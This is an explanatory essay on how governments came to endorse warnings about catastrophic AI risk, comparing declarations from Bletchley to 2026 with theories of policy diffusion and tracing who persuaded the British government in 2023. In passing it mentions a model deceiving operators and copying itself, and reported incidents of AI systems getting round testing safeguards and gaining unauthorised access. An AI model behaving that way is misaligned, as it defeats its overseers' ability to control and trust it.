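# Did governments reach their own view of catastrophic AI risk, or adopt it from others?

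## What have governments said about catastrophic AI risk, and why does it matter how they came to say it?

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on artificial intelligence (AI), at a summit the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Much of it concerns the benefits of AI and plans for cooperation, but one sentence about the most advanced models begins, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (UK government, *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), the declaration was the first major international one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

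Other governments have since made similar statements, and several have set up public bodies to study the danger. How they came to do so affects how much weight their statements deserve as evidence of the danger, but not whether the danger is real.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Bletchley definition also includes specialised systems that could do comparable harm. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, through misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. An example of misuse would be a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help, and an example of lost control would be a model deceiving its operators and copying itself to other computers. An endorsement is a public statement, made or signed by a government, that frontier AI poses a serious or catastrophic risk. A state assessment is an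 inquiry by a public body that gathers or tests evidence and could have reached a different conclusion. A government can do either without the other.

### The main statements, 2023 to 2026

Two days before Bletchley, the G7 (2023) issued a leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process. The statement recognised only a "need to manage risks", but in the attached *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* the G7 asked developers to test whether models could help with weapons, had offensive cyber capabilities or could replicate themselves. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed that "severe risks could be posed" by models able to assist with chemical or biological weapons or to evade human oversight. China took part in the Seoul talks but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen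 work on severe AI risks*. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that did not mention catastrophe. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, and ThePrint, an Indian news site, noted that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States, China and the United Kingdom all endorsed a declaration that focuses on development and deals with security in general terms. Leaders returned to the subject of losing control that autumn. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which describes "serious risks to safety and security". On 9 November, six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed the Prime Minister of Canada's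 *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists loss of control among the risks to evaluate.

Any count of endorsements depends heavily on which of these texts it includes. The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration have by far the longest lists of names, but neither is an endorsement under the definition above. The length of the New Delhi list also varies by source. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and organisations, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's web page *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

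The G7 code is a borderline case. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* called it "a tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. But the governments had asked companies to test for self-replication, which a cautious official might do even while thinking the danger remote. The Bletchley Declaration can be overread too. A comment on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the text stops short of AI takeover or human extinction.

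### Four different acts

Saying that governments have "recognised" AI risk can conflate four acts: signing a joint text, making a national statement, founding an institute and publishing an assessment. Each requires a different level of commitment from a government, and outsiders can infer different things from each.

Signing usually takes the least effort. By the end of a negotiation, each government can either accept the text or stay off the list, and it rarely wrote the text itself. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (Meyer, 2023) described that declaration as a compromise between rivals after a flurry of lobbying. Two documents from Brussels show how routine the final step can be. Nine days before the New Delhi summit, delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with a blank for the number of countries and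 a list of endorsers that ran "A", "B", "C". The adopted wording is almost identical. For the Paris statement of 2025, EU member states approved the Union's endorsement by written procedure, in which delegations vote without meeting. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), the vote opened on 5 February and closed the next evening with every delegation in favour. The speed suggests that nobody had to settle a scientific question in order to vote, but it does not prove carelessness, because officials may have argued over earlier drafts.

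A signature therefore shows that a government could accept the wording, but it is weak evidence that its officials believed every word. Of the 28 countries in the Bletchley list, 26 also appear in the Belgrade embassy's list for New Delhi (Nigeria and Türkiye are missing). The New Delhi text leaves out the catastrophic risk that the Bletchley text raised, but leaving out a danger is not the same as denying it. A change of subject by the host explains the omission more simply than two dozen governments becoming worried in 2023 and ceasing to worry by early 2026. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts the earlier summits' emphasis on frontier risks with India's emphasis on growth and inclusion. The American and British absence from the Paris list of 2025 is likewise no direct evidence of their views on catastrophe, because the text did not raise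 it.

National statements can show differences that a joint text would smooth over, because each government chooses its own words. At a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, four invited speakers all described risks from the technology's rapid development. The states responded quite differently, as Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The French foreign minister said that AI capabilities must advance in step with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. China's representative gave equal weight to development and security. Russia's representative wanted human control over AI, with each state deciding for itself what the controls should be. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and The News International's *UN security council hears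 AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that the Americans rejected international controls. Seven months earlier, all four of these states had endorsed the same text in New Delhi. A speech shows the position a government wants others to see, which may not match what its officials think in private.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without regulatory power. Founding one requires staff and a budget, so it is a better sign than a signature that a government takes the question of catastrophic risk seriously. But it is poor evidence of what the government has concluded, since a government might found an institute because it is alarmed, because it is unsure, or because its peers have one. Britain announced its institute shortly before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own at the summit. In a UK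 government press release six months later, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, claimed that "other nations followed this call to arms by establishing their own". Donelan had an interest in giving Britain the credit, and her claim that others followed leaves open whether they had reached any view of their own about the danger.

A government's reasons are easiest to inspect when it publishes an assessment. The clearest early example is an April 2018 report on AI by a select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. After hearing evidence and discussing the prospect of superintelligent machines, the committee concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature", as Ritchie and colleagues recount. The committee was considering much weaker systems, so its conclusion has little bearing on the danger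 now. But it found the fears exaggerated, which shows that it was free to do so. If a body with the same freedom finds the danger serious, we learn more from its finding than from a signature on a finished text.

### Rival accounts of the endorsements

The account most favorable to governments is that each examined the evidence and found cause for concern. This could be true even though the public record is thin, because governments' scientists and intelligence services may keep their work secret. The Bletchley Declaration fits this account only partly. Its signatories wrote that frontier capabilities "are not fully understood", and they put "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks" on their agenda. They seem to have thought they were warning of a danger before they had finished studying it, which governments can reasonably do.

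Governments may instead have reacted to the same events without influencing one another. Ritchie and colleagues write that the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in late 2022 spurred concern that Britain's light-touch approach might be insufficient, and every other government could see ChatGPT too. The signatories of the September 2026 call also cite events, in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

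Ministers may also copy a position from respected peers, either because they trust that the peers had good evidence or because they want to look equally responsible. Signing a declaration out of diplomatic courtesy requires even less conviction. The host government wants as many signatories as possible, refusing causes offence, and a non-binding text commits nobody to much. Iran and Israel both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and a shared view of AI is an unlikely explanation for that.

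Finally, governments may have taken the word of AI companies and scientific advisers. The speakers at the Security Council in September 2026 were the heads of three companies and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both warned of misuse and loss of control. Two days earlier, the signatories of the September call had cited the warnings of "leading scientists and executives" among their reasons for concern, along with the recent incidents. More companies than governments signed the Paris declaration of November 2026.

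These accounts can all be partly true, even of one government. An official might read about an incident, ask a scientist what it means, notice that neighbouring states have signed a statement, and advise the minister to sign as well. The mixture can also vary by country. A government that drafts a text may have had reasons for it that governments joining later never examined.

Relying on experts is often sensible. Ministers do not check the physics behind reactor safety rules or rerun drug trials, and few states could test a frontier model, because companies own the models and decide who may study them. The September call includes a demand that qualified evaluators get "sufficient access to assess risks", which implies that they do not already have it. Company executives know the systems better than outsiders do, but their motives are hard to read. A warning about their own product appears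 to go against their interests, yet it can also advertise the product's power or invite rules that large firms can meet more easily than small ones. A government that weighs these motives and then accepts the warning has behaved reasonably, but it is still relying on the expert's evidence.

### Why independence matters

Politicians and commentators treat who signed the declaration as significant. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said Bletchley "sees the world's greatest AI powers agree on the urgency behind understanding the risks", as quoted by the Institute of Export & International Trade. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the declaration's wording "maybe B+" and thought the number and importance of the signatory countries "very good". This is reasonable, because 28 governments are less likely to share a mistake than one is to make it, provided that each has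 looked at the risk separately.

News reports of the Security Council meeting show how one source can look like several. Reuters reported on the briefing by company heads. BNN Bloomberg in Canada carried the report as *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), and Chronicle.lu in Luxembourg carried it as *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026), from iTnews in Australia, appears to be the same report. Someone who read all three might think three newsrooms had confirmed the story, when there was only one report. If Reuters had misquoted a speaker, every outlet that carried the report would have repeated the error, however many there were.

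Xinhua's reporters filed their own account from the United Nations. Its agreement with the Reuters account makes it considerably more likely that the executives gave the warnings attributed to them. The agreement isn't evidence that the warnings are correct, because both agencies rely on the same speakers for that.

Governments that endorse a statement on AI risk can be in the same position as those newspapers. The September 2026 call began with 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the number at 26 countries by 25 September. If officials in each capital had examined the incidents for themselves, the list would reflect many independent judgments. If a few scientists and executives had convinced the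 two or three leaders who then invited the rest, it would reflect only a few, and a twenty-seventh country would add political support but hardly any evidence. Adding up endorsements across several statements inflates the total further. The Bletchley and Seoul lists contain 55 national endorsements but only 30 different countries, because 25 appear on both.

Governments' views can still be useful evidence when they have influenced each other. A government that borrows another's test results and repeats some of the tests adds evidence, as a newspaper does when it checks a wire story with the speaker. Formulas exist for weighing witnesses who are partly independent, but the main question is whether each government would have kept quiet if the danger were small. If it would have signed anyway, to please a host or stay in line with its allies, its signature tells us almost nothing about the risk.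 A claim can also be true even if everyone took it from the same source. The Reuters report may well have been accurate everywhere it appeared, and a warning that many governments took from a few experts is as good as the evidence those experts had.

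## How do policies and official language spread from one government to another?

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. Political scientists have mostly studied it in laws and treaties, such as smoking bans, pension reforms and investment agreements. A statement on catastrophic AI risk is an unusual case because it makes a claim about the world and commits its signatories to little. But a minister deciding whether to sign one faces many of the same influences as a minister deciding whether to copy a law, and political scientists have developed ways to tell those influences apart.

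Much of that research uses a classification from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2006) to a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy. Their null hypothesis is that each government decides on its own. The alternatives are four mechanisms by which an earlier choice abroad could affect a later one at home: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Shipan and Volden tested all four on the antismoking laws of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000.

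### Learning, competition, coercion and emulation

Learning is a form of diffusion in which evidence from elsewhere changes a government's beliefs. In the idealised version, officials assign probabilities to hypotheses about a policy and revise them as results arrive from places that have tried it. Simmons and colleagues warn that governments can still draw the wrong lesson from good data. Governments can also follow a few leaders and ignore what they know themselves, which economists call an information cascade.

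Shipan and Volden had no direct measure of how well each city's smoking law had worked, so they measured the opportunity to learn by the share of a state's population already living under a local law of the same kind. When that share rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city would adopt the law rose by 49 percent. The measure is reasonable for smoking laws, because cities seldom repealed them and health researchers found that they worked. It is poorly suited to warnings about AI, because a government cannot observe whether another country's declaration worked. Governments can learn about the danger itself from test results, incidents or another state's assessment, but the number of earlier signatories is a poor measure of any of these.

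Officials also learn from other governments much less methodically than idealised accounts suggest. From the late 1980s, nine Latin American countries introduced private pensions inspired by Chile's. Weyland's *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform*, which draws on field research in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru, found that officials relied on three mental shortcuts familiar to psychologists. The first, availability, means giving too much weight to vivid information that is at hand. Bolivia's budget director, Helga Salinas, wanted to contain the cost of social security when she heard José Piñera, the father of the Chilean reform, speak at a business conference, and the solution "clicked". The second, representativeness, means generalising from small samples. Many officials took the early returns of Chile's pension funds as proof that private systems were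 better everywhere. The third, anchoring, kept the new laws close to the Chilean original even in countries with very different economies.

The closest copies of Chile's pension system appeared in Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru, which had the least expertise and relied most on Chilean consultants. Officials in Costa Rica and Brazil had more specialists, considered more evidence and departed further from the model. Five countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways too, but the pattern matters for frontier AI because most governments began with hardly any specialists in it. Weyland also insists that the pension deficits were real. The deficits explain why governments wanted a reform, but not why so many chose Chile's. Similarly, a real danger from AI could explain why governments wanted to say something about it, but not why they chose the same words.

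The pattern of which governments adopt a policy seldom shows whether they learned rationally or relied on shortcuts. Meseguer modelled governments in developing countries as fully rational learners deciding whether to open trade, and found that they too would pay special attention to neighbours and strong performers. Other scholars had attributed those patterns to shortcuts.

Policies can spread through competition, in which a government follows its rivals for fear of losing trade, investment or residents to them. For example, bilateral investment treaties give foreign investors better legal redress than local courts may offer, and Simmons and colleagues report that developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors had. Competition can also hold a policy back. Shipan and Volden found that cities were less likely to restrict smoking when many people lived in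 cities within ten miles that had no such law, presumably because diners could go to those cities instead. A non-binding statement about AI gives customers no reason to go elsewhere, so competition should matter less for endorsements than for binding rules.

In coercion, a policy spreads because a powerful actor changes a weaker one's incentives. American states have legal authority over their cities, and when a state passed a law that pre-empted local smoking rules, the odds of a city adopting such rules fell by 94 percent. Countries lack that authority over each other, but they can use blacklists. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, a body founded by the G7, began naming countries it considered uncooperative in fighting money laundering. J. C. Sharman's book *The Money Laundry* (2011) traces how the task force's rules spread. Abilov's review of the book lists Sharman's channels as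 blacklisting, socialisation and competition. According to AbeBooks's description of the book, officials from poor countries absorbed the outlook of international policy networks, and banks came to treat the rules as a sign of how risky a country was. Governments then adopted rules of little practical use to reassure powerful outsiders. In a passage quoted by WealthBriefing, Sharman calls the policy "a symbol of what all modern, progressive states must have".

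By that stage coercion had gradually become emulation, in which a government copies a policy because it looks proper or prestigious. The government pays attention to who adopted the policy rather than to its results. Shipan and Volden, who call this imitation, compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching somebody touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. Emulation often leads to decoupling, in which a government adopts the form of a policy or institution but doesn't do the work it is meant to do. Simmons and colleagues cite research by David Strang and Patricia Chang on International Labour Organization treaties that guaranteed welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones. The others lacked the money to carry the treaties out, so they may have been sincere when they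 ratified them.

Researchers can easily mistake one mechanism for another. When Shipan and Volden examined emulation alone, a city was three times as likely to adopt a smoking law if its nearest bigger neighbour had one. After they controlled for the other mechanisms, its odds were about 1.6 times as high. Much of the apparent copying was a response to laws across the state. The remaining effect also faded fast, falling by nearly half when measured with a two-year delay, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Bigger cities learned more from others and imitated less. Weyland found a similar pattern in countries with more expertise.

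### Organisations, experts and norms

Other parts of social science offer explanations that compete with or resemble these four mechanisms. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking ‘Galton’s Problem’ Seriously*, complain that even the four come from different theories that don't fit together well, so some overlap is unavoidable.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called the tendency of organisations to become alike institutional isomorphism and attributed it to three sources. Coercive isomorphism comes from the pressure of organisations that others depend on, and from the expectations of the wider society. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when organisations are unsure of their goals or methods and copy others that seem successful. Normative isomorphism occurs when members of a profession carry the same training and habits from one employer to the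 next. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio and Powell recall watching consultants at WNET, a public television station in New York, during severe budget cuts. The station was under coercive pressure even though no one had given it an order, because it relied partly on government money and had good reason to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington.

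Coercive and mimetic isomorphism resemble coercion and emulation, but DiMaggio and Powell were explaining why organisations become alike, while diffusion researchers explain how one government's choice affects another's. Two ministries can become alike because they depend on the same funder or hire from the same university, even if neither has looked at the other. Normative isomorphism therefore has no close counterpart among the four diffusion mechanisms. DiMaggio and Powell's theory, in turn, has no equivalent of economic competition, because they deliberately left out market pressures. Their theory also fits institutes better than declarations, since an institute has a structure to copy and posts to fill.

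An epistemic community is a network of experts whose advice governments use when they are uncertain about an issue. The political scientist Peter Haas, who developed the idea around 1990, held that the members must also share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. He drew partly on the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where marine scientists and ecologists who had gained influence in their own governments helped win support for common controls.

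Simmons and colleagues discuss these expert communities under both learning and emulation, because experts can pass on knowledge and can also make a policy respectable. Neither heading quite fits, because diffusion means that one government's choice affects another's. A network of experts can persuade ten governments separately, so that they all agree without having influenced one another.

Experts can also affect which evidence officials notice. In the same symposium, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied cuts in public employment in developed countries. They found that governments acted on signs that a smaller public sector helped the economy and heavily discounted signs that a larger one did, at a time when influential economists had already settled on cuts as the remedy. But governments choose their experts, and may choose ones who share their views. Many scholars credit economists trained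 at the University of Chicago with the market reforms in Latin America, but Simmons and colleagues point out that leaders may have sent officials to Chicago because they already wanted such reforms. Similarly, a government that warns about AI after appointing a worried adviser may have chosen that adviser because its officials were already worried.

Martha Finnemore had earlier traced the spread of science ministries to UNESCO's urging. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which she wrote with Kathryn Sikkink, describes a longer process by which norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, spread. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. Once enough states have joined, others quickly follow to protect their reputations and to belong, which they call a norm cascade. Eventually officials stop thinking of the norm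 as a choice. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, though some states count for more than others. For example, about 60 countries backed a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

A norm cascade is best understood as a sequence, with persuasion at the start and something close to emulation after the tipping point. This implies that late joiners need less convincing than early ones, so their signatures are weaker evidence of their own views. The 28 countries at Bletchley were fewer than a sixth of the world's states, well short of the one-third tipping point. But they included the United States and China, whose support might carry more weight than that of other states.

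### Taking cues from trusted sources

Cue-taking means adopting a trusted source's position instead of examining the question oneself. The idea comes largely from research on voters, who know little about most political issues and have few reasons to find out more. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, John Zaller (1992) argued that people pick up opinions from politicians and commentators, and resist those that clash with their existing loyalties. Attentive citizens tend to move towards a view that leaders share, and they divide by party when leaders do. A broad public consensus may therefore reflect agreement among quite a small number of people.

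Taking cues from others can still lead to sensible decisions. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing insurance reform proposals, and Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), he found that people who knew little about the proposals, but knew where the insurance industry stood, voted much like people who had studied the details. The cue worked because voters understood what the industry wanted. An AI company's warning is harder to use as a cue because the company's motives are mixed.

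Legislators also take cues from one another. In *Yeas and Nays* (1975), Donald Matthews and James Stimson studied the US House of Representatives, whose members vote on far more bills than they can examine. On unfamiliar matters, members tended to follow colleagues whose judgment and politics they trusted, often someone on the committee that had worked on the bill. This is an efficient division of labour as long as somebody has studied the bill, but if the committee members were also following one another, the whole House could vote confidently without anyone having done so.

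*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments within national surveys of local officials who decide city policy in the United States. The officials read about what other communities had done about commercial zoning or home foreclosures, and were asked whether they wanted to learn more. The policies were left-leaning, and conservative officials were less interested than liberal ones. Some officials also read that the policy had succeeded or failed, or that Republicans or Democrats had adopted it. Reading either that the policy had succeeded or that Republicans had adopted it was enough to raise conservatives' interest to the level of liberals in the control condition, with about two-thirds of these conservatives wanting to learn more.

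The experimenters controlled what each official read, so they could attribute the change in interest to the description. Someone who saw only the result could not have told whether evidence or a party label had caused it. The experiment has limited reach, though, because it measured interest in learning more rather than adoption of a policy, and it concerned a zoning scheme, which is very different from a warning about catastrophe.

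An official who responds to a party label may be using it as information about the policy, or may just want to do what fellow partisans do. Butler and Pereira, in *TRENDS*, propose distinguishing the two by whether officials respond differently once they learn more about the policy's trade-offs. The label should then matter less to officials who were using it as information, while the preferences of those who were merely imitating should not change. In principle, the same test can distinguish cue-taking from emulation among governments.

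Unlike voters and legislators, national governments have ministries full of specialists, so applying this research to them involves some guesswork. A minister who follows a department's advice is taking a cue, but the department may have examined the question thoroughly. The government as a whole takes a cue only if its specialists also defer to someone else, such as an ally's institute or a company's laboratory. Deference also doesn't always lead to hasty decisions. Weyland (2009) argues in *Diffusion Dynamics in European and Latin American Democratization* that once mass parties existed, ordinary people took cues from leaders who knew more and waited for a good moment before copying a foreign revolt. Challenges to governments then spread more slowly than in 1848 and succeeded more often.

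### Why similar choices do not prove influence

Governments that sign the same declaration may not have reached their views independently. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, after a question Francis Galton asked in 1888. The anthropologist Edward Tylor had presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies to the Anthropological Institute in London, and Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since some peoples might have taken their customs from a common source.

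Researchers can just as easily mistake independent choices for copying. Many governments may respond to the same event, called a common shock, without influencing one another. Max Weber's example was people on a street all opening their umbrellas when it starts to rain. *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy* notes that governments run by the same party tend to have voters with similar demands, so they may try the same policy independently, which looks exactly like learning. The release of ChatGPT could have been such a shock. It could also have drawn governments' attention to AI and left them to look to each other for a response, in which case shock and diffusion both operated.

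Researchers try to separate the two with an event-history model, which estimates the chance that a government adopts a policy in a given period if it has not already done so. Call that chance hᵢ(t) for government i in period t. A simple version is:

log [ hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t)) ] = α(t) + β·xᵢ(t) + γ·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·yⱼ(t−1)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption. On the right, α(t) represents whatever affects all governments in that period, including common shocks. The term xᵢ(t) represents government i's own traits, such as its wealth or the size of its AI industry, and β is their effect. In the last term, for every other government j, yⱼ(t−1) is 1 if j had adopted by the end of the previous period and 0 if not, and wᵢⱼ measures how closely i is connected to j. The effect of those earlier adoptions is γ. If γ is zero, governments are acting independently, given their traits and the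 events of the period.

Researchers can test different mechanisms by changing the weights wᵢⱼ. To test for competition, they give large weights to i's trade rivals; for coercion, to states i depends on; and for emulation, to states i admires. To test for learning, they would also need to record how well the policy had worked in j. Shipan and Volden fitted a model of this general type to more than 30,000 observations, each covering one city, one year and one kind of smoking law. They could estimate γ because cities adopted the laws at different times over 25 years and had different neighbours.

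All 29 parties to the Bletchley Declaration endorsed it on the same day. If the declaration itself is the policy, nobody had adopted it the day before, so yⱼ(t−1) is zero for every government and the last term disappears from the equation:

log [ hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t)) ] = α(t) + β·xᵢ(t) + γ·0

Any value of γ now fits the data equally well. The list of signatories would look the same if γ were 0, with each of the 29 parties deciding for itself, or 10, with each following the others almost automatically. Adding a term for same-day influence would not help, because each party's signature would be used to explain the others and also be explained by them. Comparing signatories with the rest of the world would mostly show which governments Britain invited, since only those at the summit could sign.

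The Seoul summit adds very little data for estimating γ, because nearly all its signatories had already signed at Bletchley. Even if a researcher treats the two texts as one policy, there were only two new adopters after the second round of invitations.

A joint declaration also fits the theory poorly. Simmons and colleagues describe diffusion as typically uncoordinated, with governments responding to choices that others have already made. Officials negotiate and announce a summit text together, and most of the influence occurs in the weeks before the summit. A useful record would therefore show when each government first accepted the key phrases, who had proposed them, and whom its officials had consulted.

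*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 17 of the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. Registers created within two years of each other were not significantly more alike, though so small a sample could hide a modest tendency. Das and Guha argue that to identify how registers spread, researchers need evidence of links between adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical help or a shared professional network.

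Wording can supply some of that evidence. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of how Americans described smoking restrictions, found that some of the terms of debate in a state depended on how common the restrictions already were in the states connected to it. Official language can spread along with a policy. But shared general phrases are weak evidence. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national AI strategies and found support for research in 71 and for ethical use of AI in 68, with much less agreement on human rights or public participation. They caution that similar policies at a similar time may be a coincidence. A shared unusual sentence or mistake is stronger evidence, because two governments are much less likely to arrive at one separately than at a phrase like "ethical AI."

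### What each account predicts

The predictions below are inferred from the research and adapted to warnings about AI and the institutes that governments have founded. More than one account can be true of the same government, and a summit date hides most differences in timing. The last column is usually the most informative because it distinguishes governments that would change their position if the evidence changed from those that would wait for someone else to move.

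| Account | Timing | Wording | Institutional content | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment after a common shock | Soon after the event, in no particular order | Differs with each government's findings | Fits national needs and varies between countries | Each government revises its view when its own findings change |
| Careful learning | After findings appear elsewhere, with time to study them | Cites the foreign evidence and adapts the conclusion | Keeps what worked elsewhere and drops what failed | Concern can rise or fall |
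| Learning by mental shortcut | Soon after contact with a vivid example or its promoters | Stays close to the original | Close copy, even where conditions differ | Small adjustments to the original position |
| Competition | After rivals act | Stresses investment, industry and national leadership | Features that attract or reassure firms | Changes mainly when the economic stakes change |
| Coercion | After a threat, a condition or an offer | Matches the stronger party's demands | Meets outside requirements and does little more | Changes when the pressure changes |
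| Emulation | Quickly after an admired state acts, or not at all | Repeats prestigious phrases | Familiar name and form, sometimes with little work behind them | Little change until admired states change |
| Normative isomorphism | As people with the same training take up posts | Shared professional vocabulary | Similar methods and job roles | Changes with the standards of the profession |
| Epistemic community | After experts gain access, even in unconnected governments | Uses the experts' concepts and categories | Employs or consults members of the network | Changes when the experts change their minds |
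| Norm cascade | Slow start, then a rush after a tipping point | Settles into a standard formula | Becomes expected of any respectable state | Late joiners respond little, and leaving costs reputation |
| Cue-taking | Soon after a trusted source takes a position | Gives the source's conclusion with little of its reasoning | Whatever the source recommends, if anything | Changes when the source does, or when officials study the question themselves |

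## Who persuaded the British and American governments in 2023?

Britain convened the Bletchley summit, and most of the other governments there came at its invitation. The United States was home to most of the leading AI companies and sent its vice-president. If these two governments took the word of a few executives and advisers, many of the others may have indirectly done the same.

British policy changed in about three months. In March 2023 ministers thought it too early to regulate the models behind chatbots, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on their dangers. The record shows fairly well who spoke to Sunak, but much less clearly who changed his mind.

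### From the white paper to the summit

In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the British government put growth first. Ministers wrote that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action in response to foundation models", the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. The government went on to commit £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, but the taskforce's stated purpose was to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" and to encourage the use of safe and reliable models. Officially, ministers still saw AI mainly as an economic opportunity.

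Some people in the British government had already heard private warnings, according to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation that relies mostly on unnamed sources. Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had worked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had visited the White House to warn that they did not fully understand their own models. He then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of Sunak's voice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, separately warned a Cabinet Office minister, Alex Burghart, that a superintelligent system could persuade people to do almost anything. If Dunn's sources remember the order correctly, at least some of these conversations took place before the white paper, so the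 warnings did not change policy straight away.

On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. According to the joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* noted that Sunak had not publicly acknowledged an existential threat before. The statement leaves out who raised the subject and does not mention a summit.

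Later accounts fill those gaps differently. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME, for *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), that Sunak surprised the executives by turning from economic opportunities to risks. They said he asked why the executives had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to the summit that Britain was planning. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 news report, write that the executives argued that Britain could lead a summit. Both could be true of one long conversation, but TIME's account implies that Sunak was already worried when the meeting began, while the other implies that the companies suggested what became his government's main response.

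TIME's account also has a problem with dates, because the declaration sounds like the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen an advance copy, or the sources may have merged two conversations. The House of Lords committee that dismissed fears of superintelligence in 2018 had also proposed that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI, so neither Sunak nor the executives were the first to think of a summit.

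The three executives and Hinton, who had just resigned from Google to speak freely, were among those who signed the 30 May statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Sunak had publicly acknowledged the existential threat before the statement came out, so it cannot explain why he became concerned. Its publication may have helped him win support for his summit, which he promoted at the White House only days later.

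The best evidence that Sunak was following others' lead is his own speech to a technology conference in London that June. TIME reports that he said, "The very pioneers of AI are warning us." He gave their warning as a reason to act and did not cite any finding by British officials. He also announced that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research.

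In the following weeks, British officials did try to examine the models themselves. They asked the companies for the models' weights, the numbers that encode everything a model has learned. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request once officials saw that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. Officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. Still, the request suggests that the government was not content to take the companies' word.

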